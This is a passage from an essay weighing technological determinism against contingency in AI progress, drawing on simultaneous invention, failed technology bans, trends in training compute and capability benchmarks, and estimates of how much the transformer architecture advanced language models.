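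They start with cases of simultaneous invention. Besides the telephone, they cite the jet engine, which Hans von Ohain and Frank Whittle developed separately in the 1930s, and the aluminium smelting process, which Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult discovered independently in 1886. They infer from these cases and Merton's argument that technologies appear soon after they become possible. Potter's count supports this for many major inventions, although a list of inventions that arrived promptly can't show how many others were possible but never made. Drago accepts that many people see the same opportunity at once, but denies that there is usually only one way to pursue it.

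Isolated civilisations are better evidence for convergence than Bell and Gray, because they didn't share journals or teachers. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs and the Spanish had developed separately for more than 10,000 years. Both had irrigation, cities with street grids, currency, monumental buildings and professional armies. Barnett and colleagues conclude that a problem often has only one efficient solution.

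Drago's best counterexample is the wheel. People in Mesoamerica put wheels on toys but didn't use them for transport, although they built wide, straight roads. The usual explanation is that they had no suitable animals to pull carts. Drago answers that people could have pushed handcarts, and that the Incas had llamas but used them only as pack animals. He also points out that many societies never developed a state, and that the recipe for Roman concrete was lost for nearly two thousand years.

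The comparison between the Aztecs and the Spanish is also selective. Similarities between two large societies are easy to find, and Barnett and colleagues don't say how many differences they would accept. The Spanish had iron tools and ocean-going ships, and the Aztecs had neither. The broad similarities make it plausible that large farming societies tend to develop irrigation and administration, but they are almost useless for estimating when a particular technology will appear, because two civilisations can converge over several thousand years and still develop it centuries apart.

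For AI itself, Barnett and colleagues cite the two-year gap between the arrival of enough compute for GPT-4 and its training. Nvidia's revenue indicates roughly when enough chips existed, but not when someone would be willing to buy them for one training run. GPT-4 is also a single example, chosen because somebody built it. A fair test would list in advance the kinds of model that each level of compute allows, then record how long each took to appear and which never did.

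Drago claims that individual decisions brought AI forward by decades. He points out that Google published the transformer when secrecy might have been more profitable, that OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and that many of its staff didn't expect ChatGPT to succeed. As evidence, he says that experts' estimates of the time until general AI have shrunk tenfold since 2020. But a change in forecasts shows only that progress surprised the forecasters, not which decisions caused the progress or how soon another company would have made similar ones.

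### Bans, cloning and nuclear power

Finally, Barnett and colleagues argue that people can't hold back a technology that offers a large, quick advantage. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, but smugglers took the designs abroad. In the 1990s the United States tried to restrict strong encryption, but its efforts collapsed within five years as the software spread over the internet. Many countries built nuclear weapons despite international efforts to stop them.

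These bans failed to keep the technologies in a few hands, but the essay gives no estimate of how long most of them worked. A ban that fails after 30 years still changes what happens in the meantime. Nuclear weapons are also a mixed example. Only nine countries have them today, although many more could build them, so treaties and political pressure may have affected who has the weapons even though they could not prevent their invention.

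Nuclear power seems to be a case of a society partly rejecting a useful technology. In the United States, construction of new reactors almost stopped, though existing ones still supply nearly a fifth of the country's electricity. Barnett and colleagues reasonably explain this by the availability of close substitutes, since coal, gas and dams also produce electricity.

Their explanation creates a problem for their own position. If people can hold back a technology that has good substitutes, they can probably hold back a particular AI design when another would work about as well. Having more workable designs makes it easier to predict that somebody will build capable AI, but harder to predict what kind it will be.

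Drago argues that people can also bring a technology forward, and cites renewable power and the space race as examples. Governments subsidised renewable power before it could compete, and it became much cheaper as manufacturers gained experience. Nobody has walked on the Moon since 1972, which suggests that the landings happened when they did because of a political decision, and that ordinary economic incentives would have produced them much later, if at all.

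Drago hopes for something similar in AI, where tools that help workers would become good enough to compete with systems that replace them. Barnett and colleagues think this can't last, because a tool that needs a human operator is limited by the operator's time, while a company can run thousands of autonomous machines at once. They disagree about whether full automation has a close substitute. The answer depends on how useful human judgement remains as AI improves, so the history of energy can't settle it.

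Human cloning is harder for determinists to explain, and Barnett and colleagues admit that it looks like an exception. They answer that cloning would take decades or centuries to bring a competitive advantage, and that only about one generation has passed since it became feasible. The first point seems right, because a clone would take about 20 years to grow up and might be no more capable than other people. Laws against cloning have therefore faced little economic or military pressure, and their success is little evidence of whether a ban on advanced AI would hold. For the same reason, cloning isn't evidence for determinism either.

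Drago objects that explanations of this kind make the theory unfalsifiable, because its defenders can always say that a technology people built offered a decisive advantage and one they held back did not. The objection has some force, because Barnett and colleagues first made their claim about technology in general and later limited it to technologies with large and quick benefits. They could answer it by naming such technologies in advance and saying how long a ban on each could last. AI is a good candidate, since companies and armies both expect to gain from it soon. The failure of a long worldwide ban on AI would support the theory, and its success would count against it.

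### When, in what form and by whom

The claim that somebody will build a technology is much weaker than the claim that particular people will build it at a particular time and in a particular form. Barnett and colleagues have good evidence for the weaker claim when many people can see the goal and expect to profit from it. They say less about who will build the technology, when, and in what form. They even concede that some of this can vary, since they present the real choice as whether to speed up automation or wait for others to start it.

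Drago thinks it is inconsistent to call an outcome inevitable while recruiting people to bring it about. He compares Barnett and colleagues to Karl Marx, who called revolution a law of history but also wrote a pamphlet to encourage one. But Mechanize's founders could consistently believe that automation is inevitable and still recruit people because they want it sooner or want to profit from it. Either motive makes sense only if the date or the leading company is still undecided.

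In *Water Above the Ocean*, Keller accepts much of the determinist view but rejects the conclusion that choices don't matter. Determinists compare technology to a stream that must reach the valley floor, and Keller answers that water can stay in lakes and glaciers for a very long time. The Amish have lived without many modern technologies despite strong incentives to adopt them. This shows that a small community can abstain, but not that it can stop anyone else, and the Amish live under the protection of a state that uses those technologies.

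Keller's better example is the end of British rule. He thinks the United States, Canada, Australia and India were all bound to become independent eventually. Canada and Australia did so gradually and peacefully, while the partition of India displaced millions and killed hundreds of thousands. Some of the later differences between these countries have other causes, such as wealth and geography, but the deaths during partition were a direct result of how independence came about. Similarly, a ten-year delay in AI could matter a great deal to people who would use those years to write laws or make the systems safer. The delay would also do harm, and Keller mentions the lives that self-driving cars might have saved.

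If AI resembles the life sciences, losing one founder might have little effect on whether companies build more capable models but a larger effect on which methods they try. Rapid copying between laboratories would reduce the second effect for any method that rivals can see.

Bell and Gray's near-tie is good evidence that the telephone was coming in 1876, in much the form that Bell gave it, but who would control it was less certain. Western Union, the dominant American telegraph company, acquired the rights to Gray's invention and fought Bell's company in court until 1879, when the dispute ended in Bell's favour. With a different result, Western Union might have controlled the telephone as well as the telegraph.

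## Whether smooth trends in compute and capability show that single events matter little

The total computing power that AI developers use and the performance of their models have mostly grown at steady rates, with a few lasting changes of pace. If AI depended heavily on particular people and papers, both should jump when someone succeeds and stall when someone fails. Determinists can reasonably question how much an event mattered if it didn't visibly change either trend.

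### How researchers measure compute and capability

Researchers can estimate a model's training compute from its number of parameters and the amount of training data. Parameters are the internal values that training adjusts, and the data is measured in tokens, which are short pieces of text, often parts of words. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens, and the model uses 37 billion of its parameters for each token. The main training run therefore took about 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion operations, or 3.3 × 10^24. When a company keeps these figures secret, researchers use less direct evidence, such as how many chips it ran and for how long.

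In 2024 Jaime Sevilla and Edu Roldán of Epoch AI, a research organisation, found that the training compute of notable models had grown by a factor of about 4.1 a year since 2010. At that rate, compute doubles about every six months and grows about 1.3 million-fold in a decade. They recommended a factor of four to five a year as a summary of recent growth. Epoch AI later estimated that training compute for the largest language models had grown by a factor of about five a year since 2020, with a range of four to six.

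Capability is harder to measure, because AI models soon score nearly 100% on any single test. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) therefore combines nearly 40 benchmarks, or standard tests. It statistically estimates every model's ability and every benchmark's difficulty together. In the usual formula, a model's expected score is 1/(1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*))), where *θ* is the model's ability, *b* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *a* is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals the difficulty is expected to score 50%. Two models tested on different benchmarks can still be compared if other models were tested on both.

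The scale is arbitrary, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150. In data that Epoch AI collected on 1 September 2026, the highest score was 162.5, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached in June. The record had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, uses a more concrete measure called the time horizon. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays skilled people to do more than a hundred tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then gives each AI model six attempts at each task and fits a curve that relates the model's success rate to the human time. The model's 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve predicts a 50% success rate. GPT-5's was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always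 succeeded at a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

According to Globaia's summary, the longest time horizon rose from 2 seconds in 2019 to roughly 17 hours in April 2026, or about 15 doublings. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable because it has too few tasks that long. In January 2026, METR (2026) estimated that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days since 2019. In March, METR corrected an error that had raised some recent values by up to a fifth.

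### Why a sum of many contributions is smooth

If a year of progress comes from 100 equal contributions, the field would be less than four days behind without one of them. It would be six months behind without a contribution that supplied half of the year's progress.

Luck also averages out over many contributions. If 100 independent projects are run each year and each has an even chance of success, usually between 45 and 55 succeed. With only four projects a year, all of them fail in about one year in 16. We would therefore expect total progress to be smooth if it came from many separate efforts.

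This calculation assumes that no contribution depends on another. If ten of the 100 contributions needed the lost one, the field would lose all eleven and fall 40 days behind. The delay would be shorter if someone else soon supplied the missing work.

Competition smooths the trend further, because when one company falls behind, another can set the next record. OpenAI's models set ten of the 13 records in Epoch's data between September 2024 and June 2026. Another company took between six weeks and seven months to match each of those ten scores, and just under four months on average.

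These delays are only a rough guide to what would have happened without OpenAI. Each score is uncertain by two or three points, or about two months of progress. Other companies also learned from OpenAI's models and might have taken longer without those models. But OpenAI's researchers and chips would probably have gone to its rivals, which could have sped them up.

Progress has been less smooth over short periods, but a trend line through several years hides the gaps. After OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, no model in Epoch's data beat its score for 11 months, and then Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus did so by only 0.3 points. One company's success had apparently put it about a year ahead of everyone else.

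A smooth curve can also come from very few inventions. Suppose a new design's efficiency advantage over the old one doubles whenever compute quadruples. If developers quadruple their compute every year, measured efficiency doubles every year, even if nobody invents anything else. Someone looking at the curve might credit a steady stream of discoveries.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found evidence that this has happened. Earlier work had estimated that better methods made language models 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues removed individual improvements from small models and measured how much extra compute the models needed. The many minor improvements they tested gave less than a tenfold gain in total. Measured on a logarithmic scale, 88% of the gains they could reconstruct came from two changes,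 the switch to the transformer and a better way of dividing compute between a larger model and more data.

Gundlach and colleagues trained only small models and extrapolated the results to models with about 100,000 times as much compute, so the 88% could be far off. A newsletter from Epoch AI points out that they left out most improvements in training data, which may have contributed a great deal. But if their estimate is even roughly right, we can infer little from the smoothness of algorithmic progress about how many inventions it depended on.

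### What caused the breaks of 2010 and 2024

The most visible effect an event could have on these curves is a trend break, or lasting change in the growth rate. Sevilla and colleagues reported in 2022 that training compute had such a break around 2010, when its doubling time fell from about 20 months to about six.

Before the break, compute grew about as fast as chips improved. A laboratory with a constant budget gets more compute only as fast as chips become cheaper, so the break probably marks when people began to spend more. Several changes made this worthwhile. Researchers had learned to train neural networks on graphics chips, the internet supplied large amounts of data, and early successes encouraged bigger budgets. Each change made the others more useful, so it would be hard to credit any one of them alone.

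Epoch AI studied the second break more closely, comparing a single straight line through the ECI record with two lines that meet at a break. The best fit placed the break on 8 April 2024, when growth rose from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year. The analysis used only 17 record-setting models, and the 90% interval for the date runs from March 2023 to August 2024. The interval for the speed-up runs from 1.3 to 3.1 times. Epoch also found a smaller acceleration in METR's time horizons, of about 40%, starting in October 2024.

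Many people attribute this break to reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. OpenAI released the first ones, o1-preview and o1-mini, on 12 September 2024, five months after Epoch's date for the break and slightly after the end of its interval. This timing might seem to rule them out as the cause.

But Epoch's method required the two lines to meet, which can make a sudden jump look like an earlier change of slope. Its later analysis fitted separate lines to reasoning models and other models. On the day OpenAI released o1-preview, the line for reasoning models was almost five points above the other. Extended backwards, the two lines cross in early February 2024, seven months before the jump. So the April date doesn't rule out reasoning models as the cause.

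Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to earlier data and checked how well each predicted later results. On three of four measures, the best fit was a separate line for reasoning models, which started higher and rose two to three times as fast. The fourth measure, based on unusual machine-learning problems, showed no acceleration. But a break would be hard to detect on that measure, because models get only five attempts and no outside tools, and the data cover only about a year before reasoning models appeared.

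Even if the break came with reasoning models, it may have had several causes. Within a few months, developers also began to use more compute when models answered questions and more reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers. Epoch's data can't separate the effects of these changes. The three measures that accelerated concentrate on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers, so progress on other kinds of work may have sped up less.

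Ordinary models also seem to have improved faster in 2024. In Epoch's data, their highest score rose by 2.6 points in the 14 months from GPT-4 to GPT-4o, and by 8.8 points in the nine and a half months from GPT-4o to GPT-4.5. A few uncertain scores can't establish that the pace changed, but they suggest that reasoning models don't fully explain the acceleration. Some of it would probably have happened even if OpenAI had cancelled o1.

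In November 2026, METR reported a possible further break in the trend, this time at Anthropic, after examining the company's internal data for 11 weeks. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, on the company's version of the ECI. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason, and attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research.

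Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's estimate that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, but METR considered this figure very uncertain. Progress before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the change. Outsiders can't easily check the findings because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most useful.

Epoch's data on released models show no similar break, and the records from September 2024 to June 2026 fit a straight line well. METR included models that Anthropic had not released, which may explain part of the difference. Anthropic was also catching up, as its best model was three points below the record in November 2025 and it held the record by June 2026.

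A total's growth rate can rise even when none of its parts is growing faster than before. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025, and at a rate of eight times a year in early 2026. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three to four times a year and Anthropic's about ten times. As Anthropic's share of the total increased, the combined growth rate moved towards Anthropic's. The existence of one company may therefore have changed the combined trend, unless its customers would otherwise have spent the same money with its competitors.

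### Decisions, targets and chosen measures

The trend in compute partly reflects decisions to invest. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* attributes most of the growth in compute since 2010 to increased spending, and less of it to better hardware. In *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) estimate that the cost of the largest training runs has grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016. A small number of executives and investors approve this spending. Their decisions may be easy to predict while investment pays off, but anyone who extrapolates the trend is assuming that they will keep approving increases.

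People can also make a trend continue by aiming for it. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, noticed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year. He changed the period to two years in 1975, and the pattern became known as Moore's law. Chip companies and their suppliers planned around it, and in the 1990s they published shared roadmaps listing the improvements they would need by particular dates. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie argued that Moore's law was therefore partly a self-fulfilling prophecy.

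A shared target reduces the effect of accidents. A company that falls behind schedule hires more engineers, and its suppliers already know what it will need. But the industry might have settled on a different schedule, so the rate of improvement could depend partly on chance or single decisions, even though small accidents barely change it. Physics limited the possible schedules, since no roadmap could have made chips improve a thousandfold in a year.

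AI may have begun to acquire similar targets. Developers can use scaling laws to estimate what they will gain from a larger training run, which helps them justify the cost to investors. Sevilla and Roldán recommended using growth in training compute of four to five times a year as a baseline for expectations. If chip makers and electricity companies plan for that rate, it becomes easier to achieve.

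Researchers also choose what to measure after they know what happened. Nobody in 2010 was tracking time horizons or the ECI, and a measure that had moved erratically might have attracted less attention. A line drawn through record scores also leaves out disappointing models. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, doesn't appear on the overall record line because it scored 137.6, about five points below the record the company had set with its o1 model in December.

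Whether progress appears to accelerate also depends on the choice of scale. *General capability*, an essay on these measures, compares the ECI to IQ, where a rise from 85 to 100 need not be the same improvement as a rise from 115 to 130. METR's time horizons form roughly a straight line on a logarithmic scale but a steep curve on a linear one. The order of the models is the same on both graphs, so evidence about who led and when is more reliable than evidence about the shape of the curve.

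The most serious objection is that smooth growth within one history can't show that other histories would have looked the same. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a new bank account pays 3% or 7% interest a year. The balance grows smoothly either way, but after 20 years £1,000 has become £1,806 or £3,870. Nobody could tell from just one of these curves that the coin toss had mattered.

Smooth trends are better evidence about events that happened while researchers were measuring. Several companies have had disappointing models or lost senior staff since 2023. If any of these setbacks had delayed the whole field by two years, the trend would have been flat for about that long, unless a lucky success elsewhere had offset it. An early event that set the growth rate, or a possible event that never happened, would not cause a flat stretch like this.

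### How far money and physics limit growth

Determinists can reply that money and electricity limited the paths compute could have followed. If the largest training run costs $100 million and the cost grows 2.4 times a year, it reaches about $8 billion after five years and more than $600 billion after ten. No company could sustain that growth for long. Epoch AI reports that larger runs also need more electricity, mainly because they use more chips. New power stations take years to build.

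The length of training runs also limits growth in training compute. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* attributes about a third of that growth since 2020 to run length, which has increased by about 1.4 times a year. Developers are unlikely to train a model for much longer than a year, because newer chips and methods would overtake it. If runs stop getting longer and nothing else changes, compute growth will slow from 4.8 times a year to about 3.4.

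These limits make much faster growth than the observed rate unlikely, but they don't rule out much slower growth. If budgets had stayed constant after 2010, compute might have kept doubling every 20 months as chips improved. Developers would then have needed about 34 years to achieve the growth that took ten years when compute grew by a factor of 4.1 a year. If compute had tripled every year, they would have needed just under 13 years.

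Once larger models earn money, competition makes very slow growth unlikely. This pressure was much weaker in 2010, when few people expected to profit from neural networks, than it was after ChatGPT's success attracted large investments. A chance event that delayed the first increase in spending could therefore have affected timing more than a similar event would today.

Limits on compute also matter less if capability can rise without more of it. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 6.6 × 10^25 operations to train GPT-5, though the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from a third of that to three times as much. Epoch concluded that this was probably less than OpenAI had used for GPT-4.5 five months earlier, yet GPT-5 scored 12 points higher on the ECI. Training xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 operations, more than seven times the estimate for GPT-5, but it scored three points lower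 than GPT-5.

This weakens the simple view that training compute determines capability. GPT-5 seems to have gained more from better data and from training after the initial run. An account based on total compute might still work, because the training figure leaves out the compute that companies use for experiments and for running finished models. Companies with more chips can test more ideas, so better methods may partly result from having more compute. But a company can still take the lead without the largest training run, and a forecaster can't tell from chip sales which company will find the better method first.

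## The transformer: what one paper contributed and what might have replaced it

*Attention Is All You Need* is probably the best candidate for a recent paper that changed the course of AI. Eight researchers working at Google published it in June 2017. The paper was about machine translation, and it introduced the transformer, which has probably done more for language models than any other method. OpenAI used the design in its first GPT model a year later.

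Most earlier language models were recurrent networks, which read a text one token at a time and store information from it in a memory of fixed size. The most common kind was the long short-term memory network (LSTM). An LSTM must finish processing one token before it starts on the next. This wastes much of a graphics chip's capacity, because such chips are fast only when they do thousands of calculations at once.

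A transformer processes all the tokens in a training passage at once. For each token it computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. It compares the token's query with the keys of other tokens, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and uses those weights to average the values. In "the letters in the drawer were old", for example, the network can connect the verb to its subject by giving "letters" a large weight when it processes "were". This operation, called self-attention, takes the same number of consecutive steps however long the passage is, but the number of comparisons quadruples when the passage doubles in length.

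### How much compute the transformer saves

Researchers measure the value of a method by its compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more compute an alternative would need to match it. If LSTMs need 10^20 operations to reach a given prediction error and transformers need 10^19, the transformer's gain is ten.

*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates how much the transformer improved language models, using test scores from about 230 models, 103 of them transformers. It fits a formula that predicts a model's error from its size, training data and date. In this fit, the transformer typically removes 4.6% of the error that better training could remove, compared with about 1.6% for a doubling of compute. Other designs would therefore need about 7.2 times as much compute to do as well, with a 95% interval from 3.3 to 45.7.

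Estimates like these can mislead because developers often introduced new methods and larger training runs together, so researchers fitting a statistical model may attribute the effect of one to the other. Gundlach and colleagues cite Whitfill's argument that correcting for this bias might cut the estimate of total algorithmic progress about tenfold. Ho and colleagues also didn't control for how much text each model could process at once, and transformers may have a larger advantage on long passages.

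In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) used the translation results in the original paper to estimate a gain of 20 to 50 times. For the lower figure, they compared the basic transformer, which took 3.3 × 10^18 operations to train, with a strong earlier system that took 7.7 × 10^19. For the upper figure, they compared a larger transformer, at 2.3 × 10^19, with a rival at 1.2 × 10^21. But that rival was an ensemble, a group of separately trained networks that translate together, so its total includes the operations used to train several networks. A single network would have taken much less computation to train, though it would probably have translated a little worse.

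Sanderson and colleagues also ran experiments on models with about 50 million and 110 million parameters, but they tested additions to the transformer rather than the transformer itself. A combination of three additions gave a gain of 3.5 in the smaller model and 1.8 in the larger one. A version of attention that makes fewer comparisons was about half as efficient as ordinary attention in the smaller model but almost as efficient in the larger one. A gain measured at one size can therefore be a poor guide to the gain at another.

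Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers and LSTMs with roughly 1.6 million to 29 million parameters on the same web text. From each model's error they subtracted 1.9, their estimate of the error that no model can remove. With compute *C*, the remaining error fell in proportion to *C*^(−0.067) for LSTMs and *C*^(−0.089) for transformers built in the style of 2017. An LSTM therefore needs compute proportional to *C*^(0.089/0.067), or about *C*^1.33, to match a transformer trained with *C*. The ratio of the LSTM's compute to the transformer's grows as *C*^0.33, so it slightly more than doubles whenever *C* rises tenfold.

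Extending these lines, they estimated that the transformer gave a gain of about 77-fold at the compute levels of 2017 and 352-fold at those of 2023. They reconstructed a total gain of 3,360-fold from all the methods they considered, which is roughly 352 × 3.7 × 2.6. The 3.7 comes from a better division of compute between model size and data, and the 2.6 from everything else. On a logarithmic scale, the transformer accounts for 72% of the total, and the better division of compute brings this to 88%.

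### How far to trust the 352-fold figure

The estimate for 2023 depends on a long extrapolation. Gundlach and colleagues tested it by varying the difference between the two exponents by 25% in either direction. Even when they held the error at 10^16 operations fixed, the total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860. The transformer and the better division of compute still accounted for most of the gain. We can be more confident that the transformer was the largest single contribution than that its gain was near 352.

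The result also depends on the choice of baseline. Gundlach and colleagues used a plain one-layer LSTM of a kind available in 2012, without attention. They trained it by tracing errors back through only 32 tokens at a time, while the transformer could use all 128 tokens of each passage. Few people have studied how to train large LSTMs, and the researchers acknowledge that better settings might narrow the gap. But 128 tokens is a short passage, which probably hides some of the transformer's advantage.

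Comparing the transformer with a still older baseline overstates its contribution. Ho and colleagues mention a finding that it matched a 2014 translation system with 61 times less compute, but that figure includes any progress others made in the three years between.

Gains from different methods also overlap. When Gundlach and colleagues multiplied the separate gains from switching to the transformer and making several later improvements, they got 21.7. When they measured all the changes together on small models, they got 7.9. Losing one method might therefore reduce the total gain by less than its separate gain suggests, because other improvements can make up part of the loss.

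The transformer's growing advantage over LSTMs shows how one invention can produce a smooth curve. As developers use more compute, the efficiency of an unchanged transformer design rises by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but not at all relative to ordinary transformers. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that Ho and colleagues' trend comes partly from counting this switch repeatedly. Its author, who claims no expertise in the subject, guesses that other changes to the core training method have brought less than a tenfold gain since 2018.

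### From compute saved to years of delay

Training compute for notable models has grown by a factor of about 4.1 a year, so a gain of *G* is worth ln *G* / ln 4.1 years of growth in compute. The estimates convert as follows:

| Estimate of the transformer's gain | Gain | Equivalent delay |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, low end | 3.3 | 0.8 years |
| Ho and colleagues, middle | 7.2 | 1.4 years |
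| Ho and colleagues, high end | 46 | 2.7 years |
| Sanderson and colleagues | 20 to 50 | 2.1 to 2.8 years |
| Gundlach and colleagues, 2017 compute | 77 | 3.1 years |
| Gundlach and colleagues, 2023 compute | 352 | 4.2 years |

Ordinary discoveries advance the field much less. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as saying that leading companies regularly find improvements of about 1.2 times, sometimes 2 times and occasionally 10 times. At the same growth rate, these equal about seven weeks, six months and 1.6 years of progress.

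The delays in the table apply only if nobody would have found a substitute for the transformer. If another design had offered a 100-fold gain over LSTMs, compared with the transformer's 352-fold gain, the remaining gap would have been 3.5-fold and the delay would have been 0.9 years instead of 4.2.

Without a substitute, the delay would keep growing, because the LSTM falls further behind as compute rises. If LSTMs need compute proportional to *C*^1.33, progress that takes transformer developers three years would take LSTM developers four, even with the same growth in spending. The 352-fold figure understates the gap because it assumes that compute is divided well for the LSTM but badly for the transformer, following the standard advice of the time. If it were divided well for both, the gap in 2023 would be about 1,300-fold, or 5.1 years.

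A late discovery would have done less lasting damage. If nobody had thought of the transformer until 2020 but spending had still grown as it did, developers could have switched that year and trained transformers with all the compute they had by then. They would have lost three years of experience with the design, but most of the gap would have closed within a generation or two of models. However, spending on compute might have grown more slowly, because good results from large transformers helped persuade companies to pay for larger ones.

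Counting operations also doesn't measure how long they take. Two designs can need the same number of operations, but one may leave most of the chips idle and take longer. Ho and colleagues note that their estimate may be too low if the transformer also made it easier to use large amounts of compute.

A mistake about how to divide compute between model size and data lasted about two years. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI recommended putting most additional compute into larger models. They had tested only small models and left some parameters out of the count. In 2022, DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, corrected the advice with a model called Chinchilla, which used more data for its size. The 3.7-fold gain is worth about 11 months. According to the LessWrong post, the mistake made little difference until training runs became very large, and researchers found it soon afterwards. Finding it was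 also expensive because the tests needed many large training runs.

### Who else was close in 2017

The transformer's main ingredients were already public. In 2014, Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio added attention to a recurrent translation system so that it could draw on the relevant words of the original sentence. In 2016, a group at Google used attention without recurrence in a small model that compared pairs of sentences. Jakob Uszkoreit, a member of that group, later co-wrote the transformer paper with seven others.

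Outside Google, researchers at Facebook came closest to the transformer. In May 2017, a month before the transformer paper, they published a translation system called ConvS2S. Sanderson and colleagues used an ensemble of this rival system in their upper estimate. ConvS2S was a convolutional network, which passes small filters along a text and combines a few neighbouring words at a time. Like the transformer, it could process a whole training sentence at once, and it used attention to link the translation to the original. The Facebook researchers would still have had to replace the filters with self-attention, so that distant words could affect each other directly.

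Someone else would therefore probably have arrived at something like the transformer within a few years. If three groups each had a one-in-four chance of doing so in any year, the chance that at least one succeeded within two years would be 82%. With a one-in-ten chance each, it would be 47%. Nobody knows the true chances, and there is no independent second invention to learn from, because any group on the same path could read Google's paper.

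A group that found the design might still have missed its value. Ho and colleagues point out that LSTMs can be more efficient than transformers at small scales, so a group with a small budget might have tried self-attention and given it up. Josephson thinks this is a general problem, because the most valuable methods show little benefit until someone tests them with a lot of compute. He reports the researcher Tom Davidson's objection that people can extrapolate from small experiments, and that progress hasn't slowed although few groups can afford the largest ones. Josephson replies that what leading laboratories now call a small experiment may use hundreds of advanced chips.

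Cost would probably not have kept other researchers from finding the transformer for long. Google trained the basic version in 12 hours on eight graphics chips, which many university groups could have afforded. Anyone who built it could also have used standard translation tests to see that it beat the best existing systems.

### How later rivals compare

Image tasks were an early test of whether the transformer could be replaced. Transformers overtook convolutional networks on these tasks around 2020, but they also came with newer engineering. *Should attention be all we need?* (Fishman and Hancox-Li, 2022) points out that when researchers gave an older convolutional network some of the same improvements, it became competitive again on large collections of images. Some of the transformer's apparent advantage had come from practices that other designs could copy.

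For language, the main rivals are state-space models. Like an LSTM, they compress earlier text into a fixed-size memory, but developers can train them on many tokens at once. The best known is Mamba, which Albert Gu and Tri Dao introduced in 2023. In 2024, researchers led by Nvidia trained Mamba models and transformers with about 8 billion parameters on the same data. The Mamba models matched or beat the transformers on many tasks but did worse when they had to copy details from a long prompt or learn from examples in it. A hybrid with a few attention layers did better than the transformer on average.

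The LSTM has also improved. In 2024 Sepp Hochreiter, one of its inventors, and colleagues published a new version, xLSTM, and reported that it competed well with transformers of up to about 1.3 billion parameters. They had an obvious interest in the result, and the largest models are hundreds of times bigger. Still, if Gundlach and colleagues' extrapolation is right, xLSTM is much closer to the transformer at this scale than a plain LSTM would be.

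Nvidia, Alibaba and the Israeli company AI21 Labs have all released language models with such designs, in which only a minority of layers use ordinary attention. Much of the transformer can therefore be replaced today, though most of these hybrids keep some attention for tasks on which models without it perform poorly.

Without the transformer, these alternatives might have taken longer to find. Their designers knew what a transformer could do and had a target to match. They also reused much of what people had learned from training transformers, including how to prepare text, keep training stable and choose a model's size. Mamba appeared six years after the transformer, but a replacement might not have taken that long, because many more researchers would have been looking for one if they had no transformer to use.

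### If Google had kept the paper secret

Drago counts Google's decision to publish among the choices that brought AI forward. How much that decision mattered depends on how long the secret would have lasted otherwise. All eight authors had left Google by 2023, some much earlier, and they would have taken the idea with them. Google would also have had reason to use the design in its own products, and rivals who noticed a sudden improvement in its translations would have known there was something to find.

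Secrecy would also have had disadvantages for Google. *A narrowing of AI research?* (Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos, 2022) collects several explanations for why companies publish AI research that could help competitors. Publication attracts talented staff, many methods are most valuable to companies that already own large amounts of data and computing equipment, and the technology giants often worked in neighbouring markets instead of competing directly. All of these reasons applied to Google in 2017, so publishing the paper was probably an ordinary decision for the company, and less contingent than it looks in hindsight.

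If Google had kept the transformer secret for two years, the main effect would probably have been on which company led. By April 2017, before it had the transformer, OpenAI had trained a large recurrent network to predict the text of Amazon reviews, so it already had the idea of learning from text prediction. It would presumably have continued with a weaker design, while Google could have built large language models without a serious rival. It is doubtful that Google would have done so, since it was slower than OpenAI to release a chatbot even when both had the transformer.

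The effect on timing is harder to predict. Fewer people would have worked on transformers, so later improvements would have come more slowly. But some of the researchers who adapted transformers would have worked on convolutional or recurrent designs instead, and might have developed the alternatives of the 2020s sooner.

### Hardware and software that favour one design

Adoption has made the transformer better, as Arthur's model of increasing returns predicts. For example, engineers wrote FlashAttention, which performs the attention calculation in pieces that fit a graphics chip's memory. Nobody would have made that effort for a design that few people used. In Sanderson and colleagues' tests, FlashAttention cut the larger model's training time from 484 minutes to 320 without reducing the number of operations.

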